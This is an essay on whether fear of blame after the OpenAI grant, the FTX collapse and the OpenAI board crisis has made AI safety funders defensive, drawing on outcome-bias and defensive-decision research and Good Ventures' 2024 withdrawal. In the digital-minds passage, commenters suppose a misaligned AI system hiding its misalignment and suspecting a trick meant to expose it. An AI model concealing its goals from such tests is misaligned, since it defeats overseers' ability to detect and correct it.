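# Fear of being blamed for bad outcomes and its effect on AI safety strategy

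## Three episodes and the blame that followed

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. It includes technical research, policy work and advocacy, and has depended on donations for most of its history. Much of the early money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and from a few very rich donors connected to it.

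Three episodes damaged the reputation of these donors and of the people they paid. In 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy backed OpenAI, which later became one of the companies leading the race to build powerful AI. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and so did a fund that had been making EA-inspired grants at great speed. A year later OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Some people in the field think funders and organisations have since become so afraid of blame that they pass over work they believe in. Others think the field used to be careless and is now somewhat more careful.

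### The grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, researches causes and recommends grants, funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it explained why it had recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was then a non-profit that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. Under the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to matter more than anything the money would buy. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It described itself as "willing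 to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact". It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising Open Philanthropy and living in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

OpenAI then grew into a business valued at $852 billion, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. The Amodeis left and helped found a competitor, Anthropic. Karnofsky gave up his board seat in 2021, citing the potential conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, infers that Karnofsky picked her to succeed him. OpenAI (2021) introduced her as an expert on AI policy from Georgetown University.

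Critics of the grant say it helped create a company that has made the danger worse. One commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who seems to have had inside knowledge of the negotiations, called this a misunderstanding. According to the commenter, OpenAI did not need the money to exist, and Altman was happy for Open Philanthropy to join but did not much mind if it declined.

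### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was the best-known advocate of EA. Forbes and Bloomberg estimated his fortune at $24 billion in early 2022. That February his foundation opened the Future Fund, which made grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The launch post, *Announcing the Future Fund*, set out a plan to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion.

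By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth about $20 million. It moved this fast partly by delegating. More than 100 "regrantors" had their own budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the staff typically reviewed their proposals within 72 hours, looking mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the EA community. A three-week open call brought in more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund financed 69. Nick Beckstead, who ran the foundation, said in May that about five people worked there. "It's a bit shoestring," he told the Associated Press. *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022) later drew on that interview.

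In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw billions of dollars, and the exchange filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before. In their public notice, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that many grants the fund had already promised would probably go unpaid. *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (McBain, 2023) reports that in February 2023 recipients were asked to return their gifts or risk losing them in the bankruptcy proceedings. A New York court convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and money laundering in November 2023.

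### The board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" (quoted by KION). The board also removed its chairman, Greg Brockman, who then quit as the company's president. The affair ended after four days, with Altman back as chief executive and Toner and a fellow director, Tasha McCauley, off the board.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the decision for OpenAI's new board. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm blamed the removal on a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that they had hurried, had given key stakeholders no notice, and had not let Altman answer their concerns. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024)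 reports the firm's finding that the directors had not realised that firing him would "destabilize" the company.

More of the directors' reasoning came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. (Musk lost because he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).) Toner testified that no single event had led to Altman's removal, and described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped remove Altman, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever then signed a letter asking for Altman's return, he said, to keep the company from being destroyed. Ortutay and O'Brien reported both accounts.

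### Blame by association

Only a few people made these decisions (a grantmaker's leadership, a fraudulent executive and his circle, and a handful of directors), but many others were blamed too.

The blame began with FTX, and at first Moskovitz was among those assigning it. Within days of the bankruptcy he wrote on Twitter that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that "either is bad". William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the movement and had advised the Future Fund without pay, wrote that if the goodwill attached to his ideas had "laundered fraud", he was ashamed. Ten months later, McBain's article in the *New Statesman* discussed Bankman-Fried alongside a manor house near Oxford that an EA charity had bought with Open Philanthropy's money, Open Philanthropy's early support for OpenAI, and the investments that Bankman-Fried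 and Moskovitz had both made in Anthropic. So the 2017 grant and the FTX fraud were already part of the same story before OpenAI's board acted.

On 20 November 2023, three days after the board fired Altman, Roberts (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that EA linked the two failures. *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* gave as evidence on the OpenAI side that Toner and McCauley had "ties" to the movement, and Roberts conceded that nobody could be sure how much EA had contributed. Others were less careful. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote of a possible "EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down). Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* also blamed the movement,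 although it included a denial from OpenAI's own spokesman, who had told a reporter that none of the directors were effective altruists.

By 2026 the label "effective altruism" had reached national politics. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the dispute was over two uses of its AI model that the company wanted to rule out: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth described the company as "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". His remark shows that the term had become an insult, and that it could be used against a company whose leaders had nothing to do with firing Altman. The remark can't safely be traced to FTX or the board crisis, since an official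 in a contract dispute will use whatever insult is available.

Moskovitz was blamed too, although he had publicly condemned Bankman-Fried (SBF) within days of the collapse. In a public exchange in 2024, he said that the existence of a second large foundation had done nothing to protect his reputation, and that outsiders saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's worldview."

Some of this blame was fair. MacAskill had real ties to the Future Fund, which granted $36.5 million to organisations under one EA umbrella charity. He had co-founded at least four of those organisations. Researchers whose only link to Bankman-Fried was a grant from the same fund, or an interest in the same ideas, were in a very different position, but public criticism seldom made these distinctions.

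### One main donor

Coefficient Giving is the largest AI safety grantmaker, and most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, is also a long-standing donor, and the Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to individuals, including people who want to train for safety research. For a few months in 2022, FTX looked like a second source of funding on roughly the same scale as Coefficient Giving.

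When that funding vanished, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants in its "longtermist" programmes, which aim to protect humanity's long-run future and include AI safety. It expected the pause to last about a month while it decided how much stricter to be. It now had more applicants to choose between and less money of its own, because the markets had fallen, including shares in Facebook's parent company. This makes what follows harder to interpret, since a project that lost its funding around then may have lost it simply because there was less money.

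Fear of blame also has a larger effect when a field depends on one donor. If there are twenty large funders and one gets nervous, a project loses a single grant, and another funder may welcome the controversy. When one funder supplies most of the money, its fear can determine whether a whole line of work exists. Alexander Berger, who runs the organisation, called the reliance on one funder a structural risk when Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas in 2024.

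The main donor has unusual reason to be nervous, because critics hold it responsible for things it did not choose. Moskovitz gave an example from outside AI, a 2019 grant his philanthropy made to a group that later, in unrelated work, supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but people in the city still knew him as a Boudin backer and mostly disliked him for it. A public clarification helped only a little. He had once proposed giving a large sum to an independent body that would make its own grants, so that he could truthfully say its choices were not his. His staff told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that.

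### Some terms

Outcome bias means letting a decision's result affect how we judge the decision more than the evidence it provides justifies. For example, a critic might call the 2017 grant foolish because OpenAI became a commercial giant, without asking what Open Philanthropy could have known at the time. Results can still be evidence of how well a decision was made. If a funder's grantees keep turning out to be frauds, it is reasonable to think worse of how the funder checks them.

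Hindsight bias is the belief, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. An example would be a donor who admired Bankman-Fried in spring 2022 and by Christmas remembered having always suspected him. Some claims of foresight are accurate, though. In the replies to Beckstead and colleagues, a former employee of Bankman-Fried's trading firm who quit with a group in 2018 recalled telling at least a handful of people at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail.

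A decision is defensive when someone chooses an option they think is worse for the mission because it protects them from blame. Suppose a grant officer believes a small, unusual project is the best one available, but funds a university centre instead because nobody will complain about that choice. Prudent caution means avoiding a risk because the expected harm to the mission outweighs the expected gain. The same officer might reject the same project because they honestly believe a scandal would cost other grantees their access to government.

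The applicant gets the same rejection letter either way. The two cases differ in what the officer believed and whom the officer was protecting, and outsiders can rarely see either. The risk of reputational damage makes the cases even harder to tell apart. Being associated with something can lose a funder trust, allies, donors or political influence, which can hurt the mission as well as the person who approves the grant. So a funder who mentions reputation is not necessarily admitting to a defensive decision.

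A legible choice is one that an outsider can quickly see is reasonable, such as funding a respected professor's laboratory. Legibility is different from transparency, which means that the funder explains its reasons. The OpenAI grant was fairly transparent but not very legible. Open Philanthropy published pages of reasoning, which predicted that the size of the grant would surprise some readers and said that its full thinking would be too difficult to communicate.

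A low-variance choice has a narrow range of possible results, with little chance of great success or public failure. One example is renewing a fellowship that produces a dozen competent researchers every year. Legible choices are often low-variance, but not always. Funding a famous scientist's long shot is easy to defend, even though it may come to nothing.

### The question

Fear of blame has distorted AI safety strategy only if funders and organisations changed their choices, fear of blame caused the change, and the new choices were worse. They may be choosing much as they did before. If they have changed, the loss of FTX's money or an honest change of mind might explain it. And a frightened funder can end up making better grants overall if the ones it was too scared to make were bad.

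## How the expectation of blame changes a choice

A grant officer who approves a project may later have to defend it to people who know how it turned out. If those people judge by the result, a sensible gamble that fails will hurt the officer. An officer who foresees this has a reason to avoid the gamble even if it is the best use of the money. This happens only if observers blame people for bad luck and people who expect that blame change their choices. Psychologists and economists have tested both conditions, mostly on students, managers and doctors.

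### Blame for bad luck

The classic evidence comes from five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Each student rated this case twice, far apart in the list, once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one. The physician's decision scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, the gap was 0.70 points. Many students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which might have narrowed the gap.

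The students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so the death gave them no information about how well the physician had reasoned. They therefore had no legitimate reason to use it as evidence about the decision.

They also asked eight of the students whether the result should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but their ratings differed by 0.29 to 1.43 points depending on the result.

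The fifth experiment is the closest to a grant officer's situation, because it measured whether people would keep trusting someone to decide for them. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with each winning $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. When both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 less. Yet the losing classmate had reasoned better, because it makes more sense to leave the unknown deck after drawing a black card than after drawing a red one. These students were taking Baron's own course on thinking and decision-making, so I wouldn't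 assume that effective altruists avoid judging decisions by their outcomes just because they talk so much about expected value.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom read only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. That gap is 1.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread), compared with 0.53 for the same case in 1988. When the patient made the decision himself, the gap was 0.77, compared with 0.21 in 1988. The two studies' designs differ enough that the increase shouldn't be taken too literally, but the bias clearly appeared again in a much larger study.

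Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought the result should count. The 44 who said it shouldn't still showed the bias, with a gap of 0.64. Aiyer and colleagues used a single medical scenario. No group rated the decision without learning how it ended, so the data can't show how much failure lowered the ratings and how much success raised them.

*Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023) reports ten experiments on blame, which is a harsher judgment than thinking a decision was poor. Among the 2,043 participants, those who learned of a harmful result thought the harm had been more probable than those who learned of a neutral result did, and so they saw more negligence and guilt. If an officer honestly puts the risk of a scandal at 5% and the scandal happens, other people will tend to remember a bigger risk and wonder why the officer ignored it.

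### Why refusing looks safer

Outcome bias alone doesn't necessarily make decision-makers timid, because it leads people to credit them for lucky successes as well as blame them for unlucky failures. For it to make them timid, the blame has to count for more than the credit.

Baron and Hershey's third experiment suggests that people mark down a choice for a missed opportunity when they can see what was missed. Forty people rated choices between simple gambles on a scale from −30 to 30, knowing what the rejected option would have paid. Someone who turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 was rated 7.5 after winning and −6.5 after losing. Someone who took the sure $200 was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Over all the gambles, the rejected option's payoff affected ratings about half as much as the money actually won or lost.

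Funders seldom see their missed opportunities because there is no record of what a rejected project would have achieved, whereas a journalist can look up a grant that went wrong. Success in AI safety may also be hard to see, because the aim is often to prevent something. If a research programme makes an accident less likely and no accident happens, few people will congratulate the officer who funded it.

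### A worked example

Suppose an officer can make one of two grants. Grant A has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 5% chance of a public failure that does the mission 20 units of harm. The rest of the time it achieves nothing. Its expected value is 0.10 × 100 − 0.05 × 20 = 9. Grant B does 6 units of good for certain. If the officer cares only about expected good, Grant A is the better choice.

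Now suppose the officer also expects to be blamed personally for a public failure, and dreads that as much as losing 80 units of good. A 5% chance of blame feels like losing 4 units, so A feels worth only 5. The officer funds B, and the mission loses 3 units of expected value.

If P is how bad being blamed would be for the officer, A feels worth 9 − 0.05P. This drops below 6 once P exceeds 60, and the officer's choice changes. An officer with a P of 40 may worry about blame but will still fund A, so evidence that grantmakers are afraid is not enough to show that they choose differently.

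Damage to the mission can also change whether A or B is the better choice. If a public failure would do C units of harm to the mission, the expected value of A is 10 − 0.05C, which falls below B's 6 when C exceeds 80. Choosing B is then prudent, because the expected harm to the mission is larger than A's advantage over B.

| Cost of failure to the mission (C) | Personal blame (P) | What A is worth | What A feels worth | Officer's choice |
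| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 9 | 9 | A |
| 20 | 40 | 9 | 7 | A, nervously |
| 20 | 80 | 9 | 5 | B, defensively, losing 3 |
| 60 | 80 | 7 | 3 | B, defensively, losing 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 5 | B, prudently |
| 100 | 80 | 5 | 1 | B, prudently, though also afraid |

In general the officer picks B whenever C and P add up to more than 80, and the choice is defensive only if C is below 80. Much of the disagreement about AI safety funding is about C. Someone who thinks another scandal would end the whole field's access to government will set C very high, and will consider B prudent even when a critic considers it cowardly.

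The officer's own estimate of C may not be reliable either. A person who dreads blame has a motive to believe that a scandal would be terrible for the mission. An officer who sincerely comes to believe that C is 100 when it is really 20 no longer thinks B is worse, so choosing B isn't defensive, but the mission still loses the same 3 units.

Fear also lowers the risk an officer will accept. With C at 20, A remains the better grant as long as its chance of public failure is below 20%. With a P of 80 added, the officer will accept no more than 4%. An officer who makes 20 independent grants like A, each with a 5% risk, has about a 64% chance of at least one public failure, so even someone who does this job well should expect to be embarrassed at some point in their career.

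Personal credit for success could offset the fear of blame. Because A succeeds twice as often as it fails publicly, the frightened officer in the example would go back to A if a success brought personal credit worth more than 10 units, which is far less than the 80 units of blame. But this works only if the credit reaches the officer, and it may go to the researchers instead or come ten years later.

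### Grants that are safe but do not look safe

In the example so far, everyone agrees on how risky A is. In practice, an officer often knows more than the people who will judge the grant. Baron and Hershey call information that only the decision-maker has "Actor Information".

Suppose 20 unusual proposals arrive. The officer has known the applicants for years and can tell that 18 proposals are harmless and two could end in scandal. The donor knows only that one in ten could end in scandal. If the officer can explain each case and the donor listens, the donor can fund the 18 and reject the two. But if the officer can't argue for exceptions, any rule has to rely on what the donor can see. All 20 proposals look alike to the donor, so a donor who won't accept a one-in-ten chance of scandal will want to reject them all.

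The argument might never happen, for ordinary reasons. The donor may be busy, or the reasons may involve confidential facts about an applicant. The feared critics may be members of the public who will never read the file. Or the reasoning may be too hard to convey, as with the OpenAI grant.

Even a tiny chance of failure is riskier for the officer when the grant looked odd from the start. The officer can defend a failed grant to a famous university by saying that anyone would have made it. If the odd-looking grant fails, critics will ask why the officer ignored the obvious signs, and a private judgement that nobody else had accepted is a weak defence. So P is higher for the odd-looking grant, even when both grants are equally safe. This reasoning is behind the complaint that AI safety grants had to be obviously low-risk.

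The rule prevents the donor from using the special knowledge they hired the officer for. It can still be sensible if the officer's judgement is poor. An officer who can argue for exceptions can also argue for the two dangerous proposals, and may do more damage than a rigid rule if they are persuasive but wrong.

### How often managers protect themselves

The arithmetic shows that fear of blame could change decisions. To find out how often it does, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A* ("cover your ass"), surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component". The average was 2.5. Of the managers, 80% reported at least one such decision, and 17% reported that at least half of their ten were defensive in this sense.

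The managers also used eight statements to rate how their teams dealt with failure. One was that when someone finds an error, the team first looks for the person responsible. Managers who rated their teams as more constructive reported fewer defensive decisions, with a correlation of −0.31. Artinger and colleagues call a team's habit of seeking someone to blame a major cause of defensive decisions. But that correlation corresponds to about a tenth of the variation between managers in defensive decisions, and it doesn't show what causes what. A manager who is anxious by temperament might both decide defensively and see colleagues as hostile. The researchers say an experiment would clarify the cause.

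All of these figures are self-reports, and the sample was partly self-selected. Managers received the survey invitation by email and were meant to forward it to the next level down, but those who feared embarrassing answers may not have done so. Artinger and colleagues think their estimate is conservative for this reason, and because people dislike admitting to defensive decisions. I am less sure, because the survey question began by telling managers that such decisions are frequent, which makes it easier to admit to some. A decision with a defensive "component" may also have been the right one for other reasons.

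The figure of 2.5 in ten is too high as an estimate of how often fear of being judged by results changes an important decision, because many of the decisions the managers described were bad for the organisation but had little to do with blame for a failed gamble. About 35% of their examples were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates. One manager kept a senior colleague who was harming the team, because moving him would have meant a confrontation. Another 19% were about giving in to pressure from superiors, and some resulted from a shortage of staff or a lack of motivation.

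In a later experiment, *Coping with uncertainty* (2025), Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. The scenarios dealt with psychological safety (people feel able to take risks without blame) and authentic leadership (leaders are fair, honest and consistent). Managers made more defensive choices when both were low. An authentic leader made up for a lack of psychological safety, but made no further difference where people already felt safe. This is causal evidence, although managers may choose differently at work than in a scenario. The researchers' first estimate of the cost of defensive choices, in missed opportunities, was 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue.

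### Doctors whom patients cannot sue

Researchers can measure actual behaviour in medicine. Defensive medicine is care that doctors give because they fear a lawsuit, such as a scan they don't think the patient needs. It is hard to measure because nearly every patient can sue, but Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found an exception in the US military's health system, where some patients can't.

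Active-duty service members can sue over negligent care at a civilian hospital but not at a military one. The hospitals also differ in other ways, so Frakes and Gruber looked at patients who can sue in either place, such as dependents and retirees. The right to sue can't explain any difference between hospitals for these patients. Subtracting that difference from the one for active-duty patients estimates the effect of the threat of a lawsuit. Their second source of evidence was the closure of several base hospitals, which pushed many active-duty patients into civilian care, where they could sue.

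Both approaches gave estimates of inpatient spending about 5% lower when patients could not sue, though Frakes and Gruber describe this evidence as "suggestive". According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of an earlier version, the data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Patients who could not sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients from receiving less care, which suggests that much of the extra care was of little use.

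These numbers are much smaller than those doctors report. Artinger and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of US doctors reported some form of defensive medicine, and a separate estimate that it accounts for 30% of US health spending. The comparison is rough because the 5% figure is for one group of hospital patients. But a habit can be nearly universal and still change only a modest share of what people do. Even if almost every grant officer can remember a defensive rejection, the total effect on funding might be small.

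The military result also has limits. According to NBER's summary, military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be on a salary, and active-duty patients are healthier than the general population. Doctors whom patients can't sue can still be blamed by superiors and colleagues, and can blame themselves, so the 5% measures only the effect of removing the threat of a lawsuit.

The doctors also protected themselves by doing more, such as ordering unnecessary scans, while a frightened grant officer might protect themselves by refusing applications. The nearest equivalent to an unnecessary scan in grantmaking is an unnecessary check, such as a fifth reference or another month of legal review. A funder could become more defensive by adding such checks without rejecting any more projects. Its list of grants would look the same, though applicants would notice the delay.

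### Following the crowd

Defensiveness differs from risk aversion. A risk-averse person prefers a certain 6 units of good to a gamble worth 9 on average, even if nobody will ever learn who decided. A defensive person would take the gamble if the decision were anonymous. In the worked example, an officer might choose B out of risk aversion alone, since A achieves nothing 85% of the time.

Defensiveness can also lead people to take too much risk. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) presents an economic model in which managers who worry about their reputations copy other managers' investments and ignore what they themselves know. This is bad for society but can be rational for the managers. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) explains that the result depends on assuming that able managers all see part of the same truth, and so tend to agree, while poor managers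 see only random noise. A manager who fails alone therefore looks incompetent, while one who fails along with everyone else looks able but unlucky.

People sometimes take large risks to protect themselves. Artinger and colleagues give the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis. A manager who thought an investment was overpriced, but bought it because everyone else was buying, exposed the company to a large risk to stay personally safe. UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025) describes employees of the bank Wells Fargo who created fake accounts because they feared losing their jobs if they missed their sales targets.

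Suppose every other funder is backing Grant H, which has a 50% chance of doing 20 units of good and a 50% chance of doing 10 units of harm. H is worth 5 on average, less than the certain 6 from Grant B in the earlier example. If H fails, an officer who also backed it will share the blame with the other funders and hardly feel it. If the officer refuses and H succeeds, people will see that the others took the opportunity and ask how this officer missed it. Suppose the officer dreads that as much as losing 8 units of good. Then B feels worth only 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2, and the officer funds H. This choice is worse for the mission and also much riskier.

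The same fear of blame could therefore lead to opposite mistakes in different years. In the spring of 2022, when the FTX Future Fund was spending fast, a grant officer who wanted to avoid blame might have worried about looking slow. A year later, after FTX had collapsed, the same officer might have worried about looking reckless. If risky grants fell after the collapse, fear of blame may have grown, or it may have stayed the same while prevailing opinion shifted toward caution.

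### A donor who answers to nobody

Managers can lose their jobs and doctors can lose lawsuits, but nobody in these studies was giving away a personal fortune, as Dustin Moskovitz is. No employer or shareholder can take away his control of that money. Some of the evidence suggests that this should make a donor braver. Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues found that job insecurity makes employees more likely to decide defensively, and a donor doesn't face that insecurity. Frakes and Gruber found that doctors ordered fewer tests when one source of punishment was removed.

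Other findings suggest that power only partly protects people from the fear of blame. Artinger and colleagues found defensive decisions at all six levels of the German administration, with no clear difference between levels in how many managers made. However, only 35 people from the top level took part, and even they had an elected government above them. In the managers' examples, avoiding conflict with peers and subordinates was a more common theme than pressure from superiors. Donors may feel similar pressure, since they also have peers, friends and employees.

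Public exposure may matter less than expected. The managers who said that elected politicians directly influenced their work, about a third of the total, reported no more defensive decisions than the rest. Many managers still named politics as a cause, and Artinger and colleagues suggest that some were using it as a scapegoat. This is a reason to be careful when a funder blames a decision on the political climate.

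A donor can also be the harshest judge of their own decisions. Baron and Hershey thought that people might hold themselves responsible for bad luck and become "self-reproachful in their failure", though they did not test how people rate their own decisions. A very rich donor also has a public reputation to lose and, as Moskovitz found with the Boudin grant, may have little control over it. If anything a grantee does later can reflect on the donor, a grant is more likely to embarrass the donor than the funded project is to go wrong. In the worked example, that added risk could easily push a grant past the 4% limit.

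A defensive choice has the same effect on a rejected project whether a donor or a donor's employee makes it, but the two cases differ morally. The employee sacrifices someone else's goals for personal safety, while the donor gives up some of the good that their own money could do, which many people would say donors are entitled to do.

The findings about managers apply most directly to the donor's staff, who can lose their jobs and have to predict how one person will react to a failure. If the donor hasn't told them which embarrassments are acceptable, they have to guess. An officer who takes too much risk may find out in a painful meeting, but one who is too cautious will probably never find out, because the donor won't see the rejected proposals.

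## The case that fear of blame has narrowed AI safety work

Critics who think AI safety funders have become timid usually start with Good Ventures' decision, announced in June 2024, to stop funding several kinds of unusual work. Good Ventures conceded that it was probably giving up good opportunities. The critics also claim that people who depended on the money then learned to avoid unusual ideas.

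### What Good Ventures dropped

Good Ventures said the areas it left accounted for less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It kept all its main programmes and planned to keep increasing its giving through Open Philanthropy, but by default it would take on no new causes in the near term. The foundation said it had expanded too fast and its leaders wanted to concentrate on strategies they had time for and believed in. It wrote that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work, and that it was "very likely" passing up significant opportunities. It also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

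A departing donor has a reason to be polite about its grantees. But if Good Ventures meant what it wrote, it stopped funding the work without concluding that the work was bad, and without leaving the choice to the people it relied on to compare grants.

In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) wrote that the work Good Ventures would not fund included research on whether digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences) deserve moral consideration, which his staff at Open Philanthropy had wanted to explore. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that could draw on Good Ventures' limited attention, so his staff would have less freedom than before. When a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective, Berger confirmed that Good Ventures had not deferred to it in weighing the costs and benefits.

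Neither organisation published a list of the dropped areas. Readers wanted one so that other donors could step in, and they had to piece it together from what grantees knew. One commenter named wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare (including farmed shrimp), digital minds and gene editing. Others added parts of the rationality community, a network centred on the forum LessWrong whose members try to reason better and were among the first to worry about AI. (Berger announced in October 2025 that Good Ventures had reopened digital minds and would consider a few other areas.)

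Most of the named areas have little to do with AI safety, but digital minds research is connected to it. One commenter argued that if developers knew what AI systems wanted, they might be able to get a misaligned system to reveal itself by offering it something it wanted. Another doubted that this would work, since the system would suspect a trick.

### Habryka's argument

The fullest version of the complaint comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. He set it out in forum comments in 2024 and in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode with Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton.

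He argues that Moskovitz became more concerned about his own reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. In his account, a good, low-risk project could from then on get money only if its low risk was also obvious. Open Philanthropy's staff could not argue for exceptions because they had too little contact with Good Ventures, and people who depended on the money began to avoid ideas that might put their funding at risk.

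The best evidence about Moskovitz's concerns is his own comments under *An update from Good Ventures*, which now appear as anonymous because he later deleted his account. Habryka had guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about work that hurt their public reputation or was "weird" in ways that caused problems for them. Moskovitz replied that this was "basically right", although he thought such work also caused problems for EA's brand. He said he generally believed the dropped areas were valuable, at least in expectation. Later he wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

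That comes close to describing a defensive decision, because a donor gave up work that he thought did good on balance. But he took back "basically right" when readers reduced his reasons to public relations. He objected that "PR risk" was too narrow a name for them, because they also included his time, stress and sense of responsibility. Harm to EA's brand, if it is real, also hurts the mission. So although he knowingly passed up some expected value, his comments don't show that he did it to escape blame.

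One reader of the podcast post thought that talking about reputation let Habryka avoid a moral disagreement. A donor may leave a community because he objects to how its members behave, and calling him frightened is easier for the community than arguing with his objection.

A LessWrong commenter explained the timing differently, suggesting that Open Philanthropy had drifted toward the caution typical of foundations because Holden Karnofsky, its most politically strategic leader, had stepped away. Before the withdrawal, Berger had told readers that Tuna and Moskovitz were more involved than they had recently been, and that some decisions staff used to make alone would now reflect the couple's input. So Open Philanthropy's decision-making did change at about the time Habryka says, whatever the motive.

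### Rules that cover whole groups

Habryka said that Good Ventures had ended up with something more like a blacklist than a shorter list of priorities. He said an organisation that worked on a dropped topic, or had the wrong associations, could lose funding for everything else it did. His examples were Lightcone, the student programmes SPARC and ESPR, and Czech groups that did community building for AI safety and rationality. He said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed the policy to him, with occasional exceptions when the topic was a small part of an organisation's work.

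Moskovitz partly agreed. He said he had first tried to take "a scalpel to the problem", but couldn't predict from his impressions at the time of a grant whether he would later regret it. He couldn't know every grantee, so he needed "broad strokes". This resembles the earlier example of the 20 unusual proposals, except that Moskovitz had first tried judging case by case and thought it had failed.

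Moskovitz also supported Habryka's claim about exceptions. Habryka had asked him to let Open Philanthropy judge Lightcone's effect on AI risk, or to evaluate it himself if he had time. Moskovitz answered that time "is precisely the problem", and that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either. This suggests that the staff had little room to argue for an odd-looking project. But distrust of his advisers would give a donor reason to set strict rules even if he did not fear criticism.

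Habryka predicted that the staff, if surveyed, would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. A reply, apparently from Berger, accepted "non-trivial" but called Habryka's other description, a "huge shift", a judgement call. Habryka later put the grants that Good Ventures makes on Open Philanthropy's recommendation at about $600 million a year. If that figure is right, the dropped work received less than $30 million a year, or 5% of the total. The best grants in a portfolio can do far more good than the average one, so the dropped work might have accounted for more than 5% of the value, but nobody in the discussion had a way to measure it.

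### How far to trust Habryka

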